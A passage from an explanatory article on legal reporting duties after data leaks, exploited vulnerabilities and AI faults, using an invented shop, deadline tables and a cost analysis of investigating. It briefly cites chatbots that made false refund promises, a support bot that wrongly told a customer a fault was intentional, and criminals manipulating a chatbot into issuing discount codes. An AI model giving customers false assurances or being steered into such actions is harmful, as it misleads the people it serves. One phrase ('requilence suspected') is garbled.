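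| Same leak in the shop's app, exploited by a thief | Cyber Resilience Act, in addition to the GDPR | The shop, to the CSIRT and ENISA; also to affected users | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or mitigation |
| Biased hiring tool | AI Act, from 2 December 2027, if it has led to unlawful discrimination | The tool's provider, to the market surveillance authority | Normally 15 days after becoming aware, at most |
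| False refund promise | Usually none | Nobody; consumer and contract law decide what the shop owes | None for reporting |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't appear in the table because none of these events comes near their thresholds. Every American state also has a data breach law, but most cover data such as Social Security and bank account numbers, so they would rarely cover a name, an address and an order for a coat.

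A false promise could occasionally trigger a report. If criminals got the chatbot in the shop's app to issue working discount codes, the flaw might count as an exploited vulnerability. Ordinary customers who receive false promises have to rely instead on the law that helped Jake Moffatt against Air Canada, or on a consumer protection agency.

### What to write down when a report arrives

Under several of these laws, the company has to show when it became aware. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), ENISA's platform at its launch didn't record when a manufacturer learned of active exploitation, and for severe incidents it recorded the time of detection rather than the time of awareness. The company therefore needs its own evidence of when its assessment became reasonably certain.

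One report can start two clocks, as in this invented week at the shop, where the leak affects the app.

| Time | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | A customer emails a screenshot of a stranger's order | The shop must check it promptly |
| Monday 09:40 | An employee finds that the order is real | GDPR notice due by Thursday 09:40 |
| Monday 14:00 | An engineer switches off order lookups and saves the logs | May count as a mitigation, so the 14 days for a final report could run from here |
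| Wednesday 15:00 | The logs show that one account collected 400 orders | Early warning due by Thursday 15:00, fuller notification by Saturday 15:00 |

Without the entry for Wednesday, an investigator might assume that the shop knew about the thief on Monday and missed the 24-hour deadline. For each report, the shop should keep:

- the original message and attachments, with the time and channel of arrival
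- the product and version affected, and the countries where it is available
- who assessed the report, what they checked and when
- what they found about exposed data, misuse of the flaw and harm to real people
- every decision to notify or not, with the reasons and the name of the person who made it.

Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to record decisions not to report as well as decisions to report. The GDPR requires a company to document every personal data breach, including those it doesn't have to report. The shop should restrict access to the file because the customer's screenshot contains a stranger's address.

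An automatic reply can prove when a report arrived, but not that anyone read it. If the leak requilence suspected had been real and included Europeans' personal data, OpenAI could hardly have argued after seven weeks of silence that it wasn't yet aware of the leak, because a company is supposed to investigate promptly.

The shop should keep the same kind of record for the false refund promise, even though it doesn't have to notify any authority. A later customer or, in the US, the FTC could ask when the shop learned of the fault.

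From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to document the vulnerabilities they learn of, along with relevant information from third parties. They will need a published contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools. A support bot like Cursor's "Sam", which told a customer that a fault was intentional, would not be enough on its own.

### Do reporting duties discourage companies from looking?

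A company that has to report only what it knows may choose not to investigate. Suppose a search of the shop's logs costs £2,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a theft. Reporting the theft and dealing with customers would cost another £100,000, so searching costs £12,000 on average. Suppose also that if the shop doesn't search and a theft becomes known some other way, the fines and lost sales cost £400,000. Not searching then costs, on average, 10% of £400,000, or £40,000, multiplied by the chance that a theft would become known. A shop that cared only about its own money would search only if it thought that chance was above 30%.

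The worry is most justified before December 2027. Manufacturers already have to report exploitation they know about, but the Act's duties to test products regularly and handle vulnerabilities don't apply yet. Addleshaw Goddard points out that the Act doesn't require manufacturers to check older products either. For 15 months, a manufacturer can therefore reduce its chance of having to report by looking less for exploitation, at least where no other law requires it to look. The GDPR limits this for personal data, because it requires appropriate security, and a company that can't detect a breach may be failing that duty.

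The worry is much less convincing as a reason to turn outside researchers away. The European Union excluded good-faith discoveries from mandatory notification, so a company can receive 100 valid reports through a bug bounty without having to notify the authorities under the Cyber Resilience Act, provided it finds no exploitation or severe incident. Reports to the CSIRTs are also confidential, which makes an honest report less damaging to the company than a public announcement, although the company must still tell affected users about the problem.

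Legislators could weaken the incentive further by punishing a failure to investigate more severely than a late report. Outsiders also weaken it by making a theft more likely to come out. Once a researcher has sent the shop a dated description of the flaw, the shop can no longer expect ignorance to protect it. If nobody answers, she can take the same description to a CSIRT or a journalist.
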